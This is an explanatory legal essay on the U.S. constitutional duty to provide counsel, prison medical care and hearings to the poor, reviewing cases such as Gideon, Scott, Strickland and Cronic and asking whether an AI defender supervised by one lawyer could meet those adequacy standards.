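# Adequacy Standards for AI in Services the Constitution Guarantees

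## Which human services the Constitution guarantees, and to whom

American constitutional law obliges government to provide a few human services. A state cannot jail a person too poor to hire a lawyer unless it has offered one. Prisons must give their prisoners medical care. A welfare agency must hold a hearing before it cuts off a family's payments. Courts have spent decades deciding how good each of these services must be, with human lawyers, doctors and hearing officers in mind. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do much of the same work cheaply, so a government might try to meet its duty partly or wholly with software, and someone would then have to decide whether the service is good enough. No court is known to have ruled on AI acting alone as a poor defendant's lawyer, so most of the answer has to come by analogy from older cases. Those cases require government to provide less, and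 to fewer people, than many readers would expect.

### A constitution made mostly of limits

The Constitution guarantees few human services because it mostly restrains government and seldom obliges it to provide anything. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Department of Social Services* (1989). Social workers in a Wisconsin county had received repeated reports that a father was beating his son, Joshua. For six months a caseworker visited the home and recorded suspicious injuries, but left Joshua there. In March 1984 the father beat Joshua, then four, into a coma, and he survived with severe brain damage. The Court held, by six votes to three, that the county had not violated Joshua's constitutional rights. The Due Process Clause of the Fourteenth Amendment forbids a state to take life, liberty or property without due process of law. The majority read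 it as "a limitation on the State's power to act" and not as a guarantee of safety. Earlier rulings had established that government need not fund medical services or provide adequate housing. The majority added that the people of Wisconsin could create a duty to protect children like Joshua through state law.

The exceptions all arise after government has prosecuted a person, locked him up, granted him a benefit it now wants to withdraw, or made its own courts the only way to get something he needs. Justice Brennan, dissenting in *DeShaney*, wanted to draw a general rule from this pattern, under which a state that cuts people off from other help must supply help itself. The majority instead confined the duty to protect to people whose liberty the state has restrained. The other guarantees rest on their own clauses and lines of cases.

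### A lawyer, if jail is the result

The best known guarantee comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Gideon v. Wainwright* (1963). Clarence Gideon, charged with breaking into a Florida poolroom, asked for a lawyer, but the judge refused because Florida appointed lawyers only in capital cases. Gideon defended himself and was sentenced to five years in prison. The Sixth Amendment guarantees the assistance of counsel "in all criminal prosecutions", and the Supreme Court held that this right applies in state courts and that states must provide a lawyer to a defendant who cannot pay for one. Courts call such a defendant indigent, and each court system sets its own test of who qualifies. Gideon had a lawyer at his second trial and was acquitted.

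Most criminal cases are not felonies. In *Argersinger v. Hamlin* (1972), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a man who was tried without a lawyer and sentenced to 90 days in jail for carrying a concealed weapon. It ruled that no one may be jailed for any offence, however petty, without a lawyer at trial, unless they knowingly gave up that right. The opinion described "assembly-line justice" in the misdemeanour courts and cited a civil liberties study in which defendants with lawyers were five times as likely to have every charge dismissed.

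Seven years later the U.S. Supreme Court stopped the expansion. Aubrey Scott, the petitioner in *Scott v. Illinois* (1979), had faced up to a year in jail for shoplifting but was fined $50. Five justices held that he had no right to a lawyer because the right depends on actual imprisonment, not a possible jail term. They reasoned in part that going further would impose "unpredictable, but necessarily substantial, costs" on the states. Justice Brennan answered that a constitutional right should not depend on state budgets, and he counted at least 33 states whose own laws would have given Scott a lawyer. In *Alabama v. Shelton* (2002) the Court held that a suspended jail sentence also requires counsel, since the defendant may end up serving it.

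The rule is hard to reconcile with the word "all". In *The Embarrassing Sixth Amendment*, Roth (2024) argues that nothing in the text or its history limits the right to cases that end in jail, and that courts relying on *Scott* now allow people to be convicted, fined, detained before trial and put at risk of deportation without a lawyer. The textual argument is strong, and the *Scott* majority barely addressed it, but courts still apply *Scott*.

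Practice falls short even of that rule. Backus and Marcus (2018), in *The Right to Counsel in Criminal Cases*, repeat figures from a 2013 newspaper editorial: in Kentucky, 68 percent of poor people accused of misdemeanours appeared in court without lawyers, and in 21 Florida counties, 70 percent of misdemeanour defendants pleaded guilty or no contest at hearings that averaged less than three minutes. The figures are old and second-hand, and some of those defendants may never have faced jail. Still, they suggest that in many places an AI service would often be replacing either no lawyer or a lawyer with little time.

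Most people with a civil or immigration case have no constitutional right to an appointed lawyer. *Gideon* does not extend to an immigrant facing deportation, a tenant facing eviction or a person sued for millions of dollars, though any of them may lose more than someone charged with shoplifting. If a government offered them AI help, it would be doing more than the Constitution requires, and the case law on how good a defence lawyer must be would not directly apply.

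### Care in custody, hearings, and the courthouse door

The state must provide medical care to people in custody because, as the *DeShaney* majority explained, a prisoner cannot go and find a doctor himself. The standard the state must meet is low, since under *Estelle v. Gamble* (1976) a prisoner must show deliberate indifference, meaning that officials knew of a serious risk to him and disregarded it. Courts have extended the duty to patients committed to mental hospitals against their will and to suspects whom the police injure during arrest.

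In *The Constitutive Contradictions of Prison Health Care in the United States*, Pires de Vasconcelos calls prisoners the only group with a "quasi-constitutional right to health". That slightly overstates it, because committed patients and injured suspects also have constitutional claims to care, but she identifies a real oddity in that a free person who cannot afford a doctor has no such right. That person may have Medicaid, the joint federal and state insurance programme for people on low incomes, but Congress created it by statute and can narrow or abolish it. Medicaid also excludes most care for incarcerated people, so someone leaving prison may regain a statutory claim to care on the same day that he loses his constitutional one.

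The Constitution does not guarantee benefits such as welfare or disability payments, but it gives them some protection once a statute entitles a person to them. The entitlement then counts as property, which the state may not take without procedural due process, the right to notice and a fair hearing. For welfare, *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) requires the hearing before the payments stop.

How much process is enough depends on a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Courts weigh three factors:

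1. the private interest that the official action will affect;
2. the risk that the existing procedure will take that interest away by mistake, and the probable value of additional or different safeguards;
3. the government's interest, including the money and administrative work that the extra procedure would cost.

Eldridge had received disability benefits since 1968, and the government stopped them after a state agency concluded from medical reports that he had recovered. He wanted a hearing first, but the Supreme Court held that it could come after the benefits stopped, even though the wait for a hearing was then more than a year. The Court reasoned that disability benefits are not based on financial need, that the decision usually depends on written medical evidence, and that a claimant who wins later gets back pay.

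The justices wrote in the opinion that the risk of error should be judged across "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". An agency defending an automated system could therefore cite the system's average error rate. That argument would not work for criminal defence, where the usual test, from *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), examines what one lawyer did for one defendant.

The last guarantee is access to the courts, which states may not deny to poor people by charging for it. The Supreme Court has struck down an Illinois rule that denied review of trial errors to defendants who could not buy a transcript, a $20 fee for seeking an appeal in Ohio, and a filing fee that kept poor couples in Connecticut from divorcing. Such rulings generally remove a charge without providing a person to help. The main exception is *Douglas v. California* (1963), which gives a convicted defendant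 a lawyer for the first appeal.

### Adequate or equal

The claim that poor people deserve a proper lawyer can be a demand for adequacy or for equality. An adequacy standard sets a minimum that the service must reach, even if others can buy better. An equality standard requires that people get the same service, or the same chance, regardless of their means. *Gideon* contains elements of both. The opinion refers to a fair trial, which is a minimum, and to courts where "every defendant stands equal before the law". A lawyer involved in the case predicted that Gideon's name would come to stand for the same type of justice for rich and poor, but Backus and Marcus write that this did not happen.

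The U.S. Supreme Court faced this choice in *Ross v. Moffitt* (1974). North Carolina had convicted Moffitt of forgery in two counties and had given him a lawyer for each trial and each first appeal. He then wanted appointed lawyers to ask the state's highest court to hear one case and the U.S. Supreme Court to hear the other. Both courts choose which cases they hear. A federal appeals court agreed with him, reasoning that if a richer man could bring a lawyer at that stage, fairness required one for Moffitt too.

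The justices reversed, six to three. They separated two questions that earlier cases had run together: due process, which concerns whether the state treats a person fairly, however it treats anyone else, and equal protection, which concerns differences in how it treats classes of people. Moffitt lost on both grounds. Defendants like him already had a transcript, a lawyer's brief from the first appeal and often a written opinion, and the majority thought a court could decide from those whether a case deserved a hearing. It conceded that a skilled lawyer would have helped, but held that the state owed Moffitt only "an adequate opportunity to present his claims fairly" and did not have to "duplicate the legal arsenal" that a wealthy defendant could assemble. Justice Douglas replied in dissent that the state court chose cases for their public interest or legal importance, that a brief about trial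 errors would contain little about either, and that a layman could hardly supply those arguments himself.

*Ross* is the best authority for the view that the poor are owed an adequate service rather than an equal one. On that reasoning, a county that gave poor defendants an AI service while richer ones hired people would not lose in court for that reason alone, but two things weaken the analogy. First, the majority relied on the fact that a state need not offer an appeal and that the defendant starts it, using his lawyer as "a sword" rather than as the shield he needs when the state brings him to trial. Second, the adequacy test still involves some comparison with the rich, because a state may not give poor appellants a "meaningless ritual" while others get a real appeal. The opinion treats the difference as a matter of degree and does not settle how far below the ordinary service a minimum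 can fall before it becomes a ritual.

### Tools, substitutes and signatures

Whether AI could meet any of these standards depends heavily on whether it is used as a tool or as a substitute. AI as a tool helps a human professional who remains responsible for the work. For example, a public defender, a lawyer whom the state or county employs to defend people who cannot pay, might use software to search hours of police video and then watch the clips it finds. AI as a substitute does the work itself, with no human professional handling the individual case.

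Many arrangements fall in between. A lawyer may sign a machine-written motion after checking it against the file, after skimming it, or without opening it. A prison nurse may approve a hundred software recommendations a shift about which prisoners see a doctor. The signature doesn't show how carefully the person reviewed the work. If the person signing lacked the knowledge of the case or the time to catch a mistake, the software has come close to replacing them.

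In his *Argersinger* concurrence, Justice Brennan suggested that law students could help meet the new demand for defenders. He noted that 38 states already let students practise under prescribed conditions, and that most of those states allowed supervised appearances for the defence. A person without a licence can therefore do much of a defender's job. But Brennan was writing about students supervised by their teachers, and a concurrence by three justices does not settle whether software may do the same work.

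Suppose a county gives every poor person charged with a misdemeanour an AI defender. The AI interviews the client by phone, reads the police report, drafts motions and recommends whether to plead guilty or go to trial. One licensed lawyer supervises thousands of these cases a year, signs what the AI files, and steps in when it flags a problem or a client complains.

Under the *Scott* rule, the AI defender's legal position in this county depends on the sentence. For a shoplifter who will only pay a fine, the federal Constitution requires no lawyer, so the AI defender is an extra, though many states' own laws would require a lawyer. For a defendant who gets even a suspended jail term, the county must provide counsel, and the question is whether this arrangement counts. The county has to decide early, because a judge who wants to keep jail available must offer a lawyer before the trial begins.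 In *Shelton*, Alabama's highest court threw out the defendant's jail term but left the conviction and fines in place, and the U.S. Supreme Court affirmed. A county that guesses wrong could face the same result in every jail sentence its AI defender had touched.

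## How courts judge whether a lawyer was good enough

A county that must provide counsel must provide effective assistance, the quality of legal help that the Sixth Amendment requires. The U.S. Supreme Court set the adequacy standard in *Strickland v. Washington* (1984), and judges usually apply it after the defendant has lost. The defendant must prove deficient performance, meaning that his lawyer's work fell below an objective standard of reasonableness. He must also prove prejudice, meaning a reasonable probability that the result would have been different without the lawyer's errors. Unless he proves both, the conviction stands. The same test applies to hired and appointed lawyers, and courts would start from it if the lawyer had relied on AI.

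### The case of David Washington

Over ten days in September 1976, David Washington committed a series of crimes in Florida, including three murders by stabbing. The state appointed an experienced criminal lawyer, who worked actively on the case until he learned that Washington had confessed to two more of the murders against his advice. The lawyer then felt hopeless about the case. Washington ignored his advice again by pleading guilty to every charge and choosing to have the judge sentence him without a jury's recommendation.

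At the plea hearing, Washington said that he had no significant criminal record, apart from a string of burglaries, and that he had been under extreme stress because he could not support his family. The judge answered that he had "a great deal of respect" for people who admit responsibility. The lawyer relied on that exchange at sentencing. He talked to Washington about his background and telephoned Washington's wife and mother, but he did not meet them, look for other character witnesses or request a psychiatric examination. By offering no new evidence, he kept prosecutors from cross-examining Washington or calling their own psychiatrist. He also persuaded the judge to exclude Washington's criminal record. The judge imposed three death sentences.

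Washington later produced statements from 14 friends, neighbours and relatives who would have testified for him, and two expert reports that described him as depressed about money but not extremely disturbed. The Supreme Court upheld the sentences, and Florida executed him two months later. Eight of the nine justices accepted the new test, though one of them, Justice Brennan, would have vacated the death sentence because he considered all executions unconstitutional.

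### Deficient performance

Justice O'Connor, writing for the majority, told judges to measure a lawyer's work by "reasonableness under prevailing professional norms", considering all the circumstances. She said a lawyer's basic duties include being loyal to the client, avoiding conflicts of interest, consulting him on important decisions, keeping him informed, and having enough skill and knowledge to test the prosecution's case. The American Bar Association (ABA), a national lawyers' organisation, publishes standards for defence work, but judges may use them only as guides.

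The defendant must identify specific things the lawyer did or failed to do. The judge evaluates them from the lawyer's position at the time, without hindsight, and strongly presumes that the lawyer acted reasonably. The defendant must overcome the possibility that the lawyer was following a sound strategy.

How much courts defer to a lawyer's strategy depends on how well he investigated before choosing it. Strategic choices made after a thorough investigation of the law and the facts are "virtually unchallengeable". If he investigated less, his choice is reasonable only to the extent that professional judgment supported limiting the investigation. A lawyer may also drop a line of inquiry if what the client told him gives him reason to think it would be useless or harmful.

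The majority thought Washington's lawyer easily met this standard, since he knew the judge's views and could guess from talking to his client that character evidence would add little. Justice Marshall dissented, arguing that the lawyer could not reasonably reject witnesses without seriously trying to find out what they would say. His objection is hard to answer under the majority's own rule about investigation, and it shows how heavily the majority relied on the presumption that the lawyer had acted reasonably.

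Judges assess a lawyer's work by the professional norms of its time, so a later rise in standards does not help people whose cases are already over. FindLaw's *Sixth Amendment Right to Effective Assistance of Counsel* gives two examples. In *Bobby v. Van Hook* (2009), the Supreme Court refused to judge a lawyer's work in the 1980s by ABA guidelines from 2003. In *Maryland v. Kulbicki* (2015), it excused lawyers for not challenging a method of bullet-fragment analysis that courts widely accepted at the time of the trial.

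### Prejudice, and what a "reasonable probability" means

The majority defined a reasonable probability as one "sufficient to undermine confidence in the outcome". It rejected a looser rule requiring only some conceivable effect on the result, because almost everything a lawyer does would meet it. It also rejected a stricter rule requiring the defendant to show that the error more likely than not changed the result. The legal system ordinarily protects final verdicts because it assumes the trial was fair, and O'Connor reasoned that this assumption is weaker when the defendant lacked a competent lawyer.

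A reasonable probability can therefore be less than an even chance. Suppose a lawyer forgets to call an alibi witness and the jury convicts. A court estimates a 30 percent chance that the jury would not have convicted if it had heard the witness. The defendant would probably have lost anyway, so he would fail a more-likely-than-not test. Under *Strickland* he can still win if a 30 percent chance is enough to undermine the court's confidence in the verdict. Among 100 defendants in his position, about 30 would have escaped conviction with a competent lawyer, and a more-likely-than-not test would not give any of them a new trial. If the witness was so unconvincing that the chance was only 2 percent, the defendant would presumably lose under either test. These percentages are illustrations, since the Supreme Court has never set a numerical threshold.

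The judge weighs the error against all the evidence, so a thinly supported verdict is easier to overturn than a well supported one. The judge must also assume that whoever decided the case would have followed the law, so a defendant can't argue that a better lawyer might have found him a lenient judge or a jury willing to ignore the statute. The Court went further in *Lockhart v. Fretwell* (1993), where a lawyer had missed an objection that would have worked at the time but rested on a precedent that was later overruled. The Court refused relief because it thought a new sentencing would be a windfall for the defendant.

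Courts presume prejudice in a few situations, including when a conflict of interest actually affected the lawyer's work and when a defendant was constructively denied counsel, meaning that a lawyer was formally present but courts treat the defendant as having had none. The Supreme Court explained constructive denial in *United States v. Cronic*, decided the same day as *Strickland*. In ordinary cases, a court may consider prejudice first and, if it finds none, need not decide whether the lawyer performed badly. The *Strickland* majority expected this to happen often.

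### Guilty pleas

Most convictions come from guilty pleas rather than trials. In *Missouri v. Frye* (2012), the Supreme Court put the share at 97 percent in federal courts and 94 percent in state courts. Judges reviewing a lawyer's work in these cases have to ask what would have happened in the plea negotiation.

The basic rule comes from *Hill v. Lockhart* (1985). William Hill pleaded guilty in Arkansas after his lawyer misinformed him about how soon he could get parole. The Court held that such a defendant must show a reasonable probability that, with proper advice, he would have refused the plea and insisted on a trial. Hill lost because he had never claimed that he would have done so.

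In *Padilla v. Kentucky* (2010), a lawyer wrongly told a long-settled immigrant that he need not worry about deportation if he pleaded guilty to a drug charge. The Court held that a defence lawyer must tell a noncitizen client whether a plea carries a risk of deportation, and that saying nothing is also deficient. It left the lower courts to decide whether the bad advice had prejudiced the defendant. *Lee v. United States* (2017), which Backus and Marcus treat as an application of *Padilla*, shows how a defendant can prove prejudice. Jae Lee had almost no defence to a drug charge, but he persuaded the Court that he would never have pleaded guilty if he had known he would be deported, since even a small chance at trial can be worth taking for someone who cares most about staying in the country.

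In the two 2012 cases, lawyers made the opposite mistake, and their clients lost good offers. Galin Frye's lawyer never told him that prosecutors had offered deals, including one with a recommended 90 days in jail. Frye later pleaded guilty without a deal and got three years. In *Lafler v. Cooper*, Anthony Cooper rejected an offer of 51 to 85 months after his lawyer wrongly advised him that the facts could not support a conviction for attempted murder. He went to trial and got 185 to 360 months. The Court held, five to four in both cases, that a defendant can win, even if he later had a fair trial, by showing a reasonable probability that he would have accepted the offer, that neither the prosecutor nor the judge would have blocked it, and that the result would have been lighter.

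In the imagined county whose AI defender advises people whether to plead guilty, most complaints about its work would be of these kinds.

King (2013), in *Enforcing Effective Assistance After Martinez*, describes a form that some prosecutors in Tennessee adopted after *Frye* and *Lafler*. They would make no plea offer unless the defence lawyer signed a statement of its terms and confirmed that he had passed it on to the defendant. A defendant who wanted a trial had to sign a statement that he "knowingly rejects" the offer. Such forms should prevent lawyers from failing to pass on offers, as Frye's lawyer did. They are much weaker evidence that the lawyer gave good advice, but King expects them to make later claims of ineffective assistance harder to win.

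### Two lawyers who needed experts

Two murder cases show what separates a winning claim from a losing one. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Hinton v. Alabama* (2014), the only physical evidence was a revolver from the home where Anthony Ray Hinton lived and six bullets. The state's experts said the revolver had fired the bullets, which tied Hinton to the killing of two restaurant managers in 1985. Hinton's lawyer needed an expert to rebut them but believed Alabama would pay no more than $1,000. He found nobody good at that price and called a man he considered inadequate, whom prosecutors discredited on cross-examination. The law actually allowed any reasonable expense, and Courthouse News reported that the lawyer had not taken up the trial court's offer of more money.

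The justices unanimously found the lawyer's performance deficient, without hearing oral argument. The UNC School of Government's *Ineffective Assistance* (2014) explains that the deficiency was an "inexcusable mistake of law" that led him to use an expert he thought inadequate. The justices did not object to the choice of a weak expert, which they called a typical strategic decision. They sent the question of prejudice back to Alabama. The Death Penalty Information Center's *Supreme Court Returns Case to Alabama* reports that three later experts could not conclude that the revolver fired the bullets. Hinton won a new trial, and prosecutors dropped the charges in 2015, after he had spent nearly 30 years in custody.

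In *Harrington v. Richter* (2011), the U.S. Supreme Court considered the case of a defense lawyer who called no forensic expert. Two men had been shot in a drug dealer's house in California, one of them fatally. Joshua Richter's lawyer argued that the dead man was shot in crossfire in the bedroom doorway, where there was a pool of blood that nobody had tested, and not on the couch, as the prosecution claimed. The prosecution responded with blood evidence. Richter's lawyer drew useful concessions from the prosecution's witnesses on cross-examination, but the jury convicted Richter. While serving life without parole, he argued that a competent lawyer would have consulted blood experts.

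A federal appeals court agreed with Richter, but the Supreme Court reversed, with no justice dissenting. Justice Kennedy wrote that a competent lawyer could have chosen to avoid the blood evidence, because tests might have shown that Richter's story was false. It did not matter whether Richter's lawyer had reasoned that way, because judges ask whether the conduct was objectively reasonable. They may credit a strategy the lawyer never confirmed if it does not contradict the evidence of what the lawyer did. Kennedy wrote that courts must decide whether the lawyer was incompetent, not whether he "deviated from best practices or most common custom".

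Kennedy also wrote that prejudice requires a "substantial, not just conceivable" chance of a different result, and that the gap between *Strickland* and a more-likely-than-not rule is slight. Both statements draw on the 1984 opinion, but their emphasis is less favorable to defendants. A judge who took the second one literally could rule against the man with a 30 percent chance in the earlier example.

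Richter faced a further obstacle because he had brought a federal habeas corpus case, in which a prisoner asks a federal court to rule that the state is holding him unlawfully. Under a 1996 statute, the federal court must respect a state court's ruling on the claim if fair-minded judges could disagree about whether it was correct. The California Supreme Court had rejected Richter's claim in a single sentence, so federal judges had to consider what reasons might have supported the ruling. They then had to decide whether there was "any reasonable argument" that his lawyer had met a standard that was already lenient. Hinton did not face this second layer of deference because his case reached the justices directly from the state courts.

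### How often claims succeed

Defendants seldom win relief by claiming that their lawyer was inadequate. The best available figures come from King, who gathered records from federal courts and the few states that could supply them. Most of the data are from 2003 to 2012, and states counted relief in different ways.

| Court and period | Cases | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Federal courts, petitions filed 2003–04 | More than 2,300 non-death-penalty cases brought by state prisoners | Under 1% won on any claim; two won because of their trial lawyer |
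| Federal courts in Michigan, 2005–10 | About 2,100 petitions attacking the trial lawyer (estimate) | About 1.3% won on that claim |
| Michigan appeals from Wayne County, 2008–11 | More than 1,200 decisions on all issues | Five won because of their trial lawyer |
| Washington State, 2008–11 | 3,801 petitions on all issues | About 1% won; another 4.5% went to trial courts, outcome unknown |
| South Carolina, 2010–11 | 1,727 cases on all issues | At most 2.4% won anything |
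| Pennsylvania, petitions filed in 2011 | 1,377 cases on all issues | About 18% won something; under 2% clearly got a new trial or withdrew a plea |

About half of the federal petitions in the first row complained about a lawyer, so roughly one in 600 of those succeeded on the ground that the trial lawyer was ineffective. An older study that King cites, of four states in the early 1990s, found that 8 percent of claims of ineffective assistance succeeded.

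Death-row prisoners have succeeded more often. A study by Eric Freedman and David Dow, summarised in the Death Penalty Information Center's *Since 1996 Federal Courts Have Cut Back in Granting Any Relief*, found that about 40 percent of those who went to federal court before the 1996 statute succeeded, compared with 12 percent between 2000 and 2006. Those figures cover every type of claim.

Many claims surely fail because the lawyer did nothing wrong, but these numbers do not show that 99 lawyers in 100 do good work, because many prisoners have no realistic way to prove their lawyer's mistakes. Only 7 percent of the federal petitioners King studied had a lawyer for their petition, and fewer than 1 percent got an evidentiary hearing. The lack of a lawyer does not fully explain the low success rate, though, because defendants in Michigan have one when they raise these claims on appeal and still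 rarely win.

Most convicted people never file a claim. In the states King could measure, petitions filed after conviction amounted to roughly 3 or 4 percent of felony convictions. Many prisoners finish their sentences before they are allowed to file, and those who pleaded guilty risk facing the original, heavier charges if they win. Someone serving 30 days for a misdemeanour would almost certainly be released before a court reviewed his lawyer's work.

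Claims that a lawyer was ineffective are also hard to bring. Finneran (2025), in *An Ineffective State of Justice*, points out that many states discourage or forbid these claims on direct appeal and send them to later proceedings, where the prisoner has no federal right to a lawyer. A prisoner who does have one may have no remedy if that lawyer makes mistakes. In *Martinez v. Ryan* (2012) the Supreme Court let federal judges hear some claims that state prisoners had lost because they had no lawyer, or a poor one, in those later proceedings. King predicted that the ruling would make little difference, and in *Shinn v. Ramirez* (2022) the Court sharply limited the new evidence that such prisoners could use. Haikal (2025) argues that the Court's conservative majority put finality and deference to state courts ahead of fairness in its rulings on ineffective-lawyer claims between 2020 and 2023.

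### Why the majority refused detailed rules

In *Strickland*, the U.S. Supreme Court declined to give defence lawyers a checklist, although the appeals court in the case had drawn up specific standards for investigation and some other courts had done the same for defence work more generally. The majority reasoned that no set of rules could cover the variety of cases, and that even the best lawyers would defend the same client differently. A checklist might also distract a lawyer from fighting for his client or limit his freedom to choose tactics. The majority feared that convictions would lead to second trials over the defence lawyer's performance, and that lawyers would become reluctant to accept appointed cases. O'Connor wrote that the purpose of the guarantee is to ensure a fair trial, not to improve the quality of legal representation.

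Marshall thought lawyers and judges would learn "almost nothing" from the resulting standard. He agreed that tactics need room for judgment, but he listed tasks that depend little on tactics and for which courts could set uniform standards: preparing for trial, applying for bail, conferring with the client, objecting in time to a judge's significant errors, and filing a notice of appeal when there are grounds for one. With this distinction he answered much of the majority's argument about variety, since a lawyer who must meet his client before trial is still free to choose any defence.

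The fear that a checklist would lead to endless litigation has also held up poorly. *Validating the Right to Counsel* describes how claims under the *Strickland* test came to dominate federal habeas cases even without one.

### Criticisms of the test

Marshall objected to the prejudice rule partly because a bad lawyer can keep evidence of his failure out of the record. A transcript shows what the lawyer did in court, but not the witness he never interviewed or the weakness he never exposed. Daniel Larsen's case, which Backus and Marcus recount, is an example. A California jury convicted him in 1999 of possessing an illegal knife, and he received 28 years to life. His lawyer knew of several witnesses who would have said that the police had the wrong man, but called none of them. No one raised the lawyer's failure in Larsen's state appeals. An innocence project eventually raised it, a federal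 judge found the witnesses credible, and Larsen left prison in 2013.

The same problem affects cases in which the evidence of guilt looks strong, since it may look that way only because the lawyer left it unchallenged. In 1982 a Louisiana jury convicted Henry James of rape after the victim identified him. His lawyer had a laboratory result showing that the attacker's body fluids could not have come from James, but never told the jury. DNA testing freed James in 2011. The majority's position still has some force, because a new trial is expensive and may be pointless if any jury would convict. Marshall's objection of principle, which he considered more fundamental, was that even a plainly guilty defendant was entitled to a trial in which an able lawyer defended him.

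The prejudice rule can excuse very poor work. Robert Wayne Holsey's lead lawyer drank a quart of vodka every night of his death-penalty trial in Georgia and later testified that he probably should not have been representing anybody. A federal appeals court let the death sentence stand because most of the panel thought the lawyer's performance had not affected the outcome, and Georgia executed Holsey in 2014. In 2016, a federal judge in Kentucky rejected another prisoner's claim and wrote that the Constitution does not protect a defendant from having a "really bad" lawyer.

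Another weakness of the test is that courts apply it after the fact, to one lawyer and one defendant at a time. O'Connor reasoned that government is not responsible for a lawyer's errors and so cannot prevent them. That is plausible when a well-supported lawyer misses a deadline, but much less so when the state has given him too many clients to interview. A ruling that he performed badly may win his client a new trial, but it does not reduce his caseload. King concludes that ensuring competent defence will take something other than reviewing convictions one by one.

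If judges base the professional norm on ordinary practice among overloaded defenders, common neglect can start to look reasonable. Marshall asked whether the "reasonably competent attorney" was a well-paid private lawyer or an appointed one with little time and money, and whether the standard could vary from place to place. The majority did not answer. *Padilla* suggests that the norm does not always fall to common practice, since the Court relied on professional guidance to require advice that many lawyers had not been giving. In *Richter*, Kennedy also distinguished competence from common practice, but he used the distinction to protect a lawyer who may have done less than others would have. In neither case did the Court say how much time or money a reasonable defence requires.

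## When having a lawyer counts as having none

Most claims against defence lawyers fail because the defendant cannot prove prejudice, according to *Dreaming of Effective Assistance*, an article in the Temple Law Review. A defendant who was constructively denied counsel does not have to prove it. If judges treated being represented by an AI defender as constructive denial, a county could lose its convictions however well the software had worked.

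### Why Cronic lost

The exception comes from the U.S. Supreme Court's *United States v. Cronic* (1984). After investigating for over four and a half years, federal prosecutors accused Harrison Cronic of running a scheme that moved more than $9.4 million in unfunded cheques between banks in Florida and Oklahoma. Cronic's own lawyer withdrew shortly before trial, and the judge appointed a young property lawyer who had never tried a jury case and gave him 25 days to prepare. Two co-defendants testified against Cronic, the new lawyer called no witnesses, and the judge sentenced Cronic to 25 years.

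An appeals court reversed Cronic's conviction without examining what his lawyer had done. It inferred that the lawyer could not have defended him properly, based on the time the lawyer had, his inexperience, the gravity of the charge, the complexity of possible defences and the difficulty of reaching witnesses.

All nine justices voted to reverse that ruling. Justice Stevens wrote that courts may presume harm only in circumstances so likely to hurt the defendant that it is not worth the cost of finding out whether they did. Apart from conflicts of interest, he described three:

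1. the defendant had no lawyer at a critical stage of the case;
2. the lawyer entirely failed to test the prosecution's case;
3. a lawyer was available, but even a fully competent one was very unlikely to have been able to help.

His example of the third was *Powell v. Alabama* (1932), a capital case. The trial judge had appointed "all the members of the bar" for the arraignment, so no particular lawyer was responsible for the defendants. On the morning of trial, the judge gave the case to a visiting Tennessee lawyer who had not prepared and did not know local procedure.

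Cronic's situation was much less extreme. Nobody disputed that the bank transactions had happened, so the only real question his lawyer had to prepare for was whether Cronic intended to defraud. The government had already sorted the records, which made the defence easier, and Stevens noted that every experienced defence lawyer once tried a first case. Cronic could still argue under *Strickland* that his lawyer had made specific errors, and the Court sent the case back for those claims to be considered.

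The appeals court's list included inexperience and lack of time, both common complaints about appointed lawyers. The justices would not infer a violation from them, so the client of an overworked defender seldom benefits from the exception. The Court narrowed the exception again in *Bell v. Cone* (2002), where it said a lawyer's failure to test the prosecution's case must be complete.

### A sleeping lawyer and a lawyer on the telephone

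A lawyer can be in the courtroom and still count as absent, as the Fifth Circuit held in *Burdine v. Johnson* (2001). A Texas jury had convicted Calvin Burdine of capital murder after less than 13 hours of proceedings. Three jurors and a court clerk later testified that his appointed lawyer, Joe Cannon, repeatedly nodded off while the prosecution presented its evidence, though Cannon said he closed his eyes to concentrate. One juror remembered him nodding off as many as ten times, once for at least ten minutes.

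Texas argued that dozing was a form of poor performance, like drunkenness, and that Burdine could not say what evidence Cannon had slept through. Nine of the 14 judges rejected both points. They reasoned that a drunk lawyer still exercises judgment, though perhaps badly, while a sleeping one cannot analyse, object or listen. The distinction fits the ruling against Robert Wayne Holsey, whose lawyer drank heavily. The majority also refused to limit the exception to absences the state had caused. But they confined their ruling to "egregious facts" and declined to say that all dozing would qualify.

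A lawyer's short absence from trial may not count as having no lawyer. The Wisconsin State Public Defender's *Brief absence of attorney during testimony regarding co-defendants wasn't per se ineffective* (2015) summarises *Woods v. Donald*, in which a Michigan lawyer missed about ten minutes of testimony about his client's co-defendants. A federal appeals court presumed harm, and the Supreme Court reversed.

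The case closest to AI representation is probably the U.S. Supreme Court's *Wright v. Van Patten* (2008). Joseph Van Patten, charged in Wisconsin with intentional homicide, pleaded no contest to a reduced charge with his lawyer on speakerphone. He received the maximum sentence of 25 years. A state appeals court applied *Strickland* and found nothing wrong with the lawyer's work. It noted that Van Patten had told the judge he was satisfied and had turned down an offer to speak with the lawyer privately by phone.

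A federal appeals court applied *Cronic* instead. Its judges pointed out that Van Patten had stood alone before the judge and prosecutor. His lawyer could not see whether he looked confused or was changing his mind, and anyone in the courtroom could have overheard the two of them talking.

The Supreme Court reversed on a narrow ground, with no justice dissenting. Because Van Patten had brought a federal habeas case, he could win only if the state court had contradicted or unreasonably applied law the Supreme Court had clearly established. The Court had never decided whether a lawyer on a speakerphone counts as absent, so he lost. The justices left "for another day" whether a lawyer on the telephone satisfies the Sixth Amendment.

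Stevens, who had written *Cronic*, agreed with the result but thought the federal appeals court had understood his opinion correctly. He explained that he had referred to the "presence" of counsel without adding "in open court" because nobody in 1984 was thinking about lawyers who were not "present in the flesh". *Van Patten* should not be cited as approval of remote lawyers, let alone of software. But the majority did say that a lawyer is not absent merely because he would probably have performed better in person.

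### An appointment is not assistance

European judges have been readier to find a violation when an appointed lawyer does not act for the client, as the European Court of Human Rights did in *Artico v. Italy* (1980). Ettore Artico, an accountant, was challenging fraud convictions in Italy's highest criminal court, which appointed a Rome lawyer for him in August 1972. The lawyer replied that he had other commitments, and later that his health did not allow such demanding work. Artico repeatedly asked for a replacement, but the Italian court's registry told him that an appointed lawyer was not entitled to refuse. In November 1973 the court rejected his challenge without any lawyer having acted for him. He had argued that the time limit for punishing the offences had passed, and in 1975 the same court accepted that argument for most of them.

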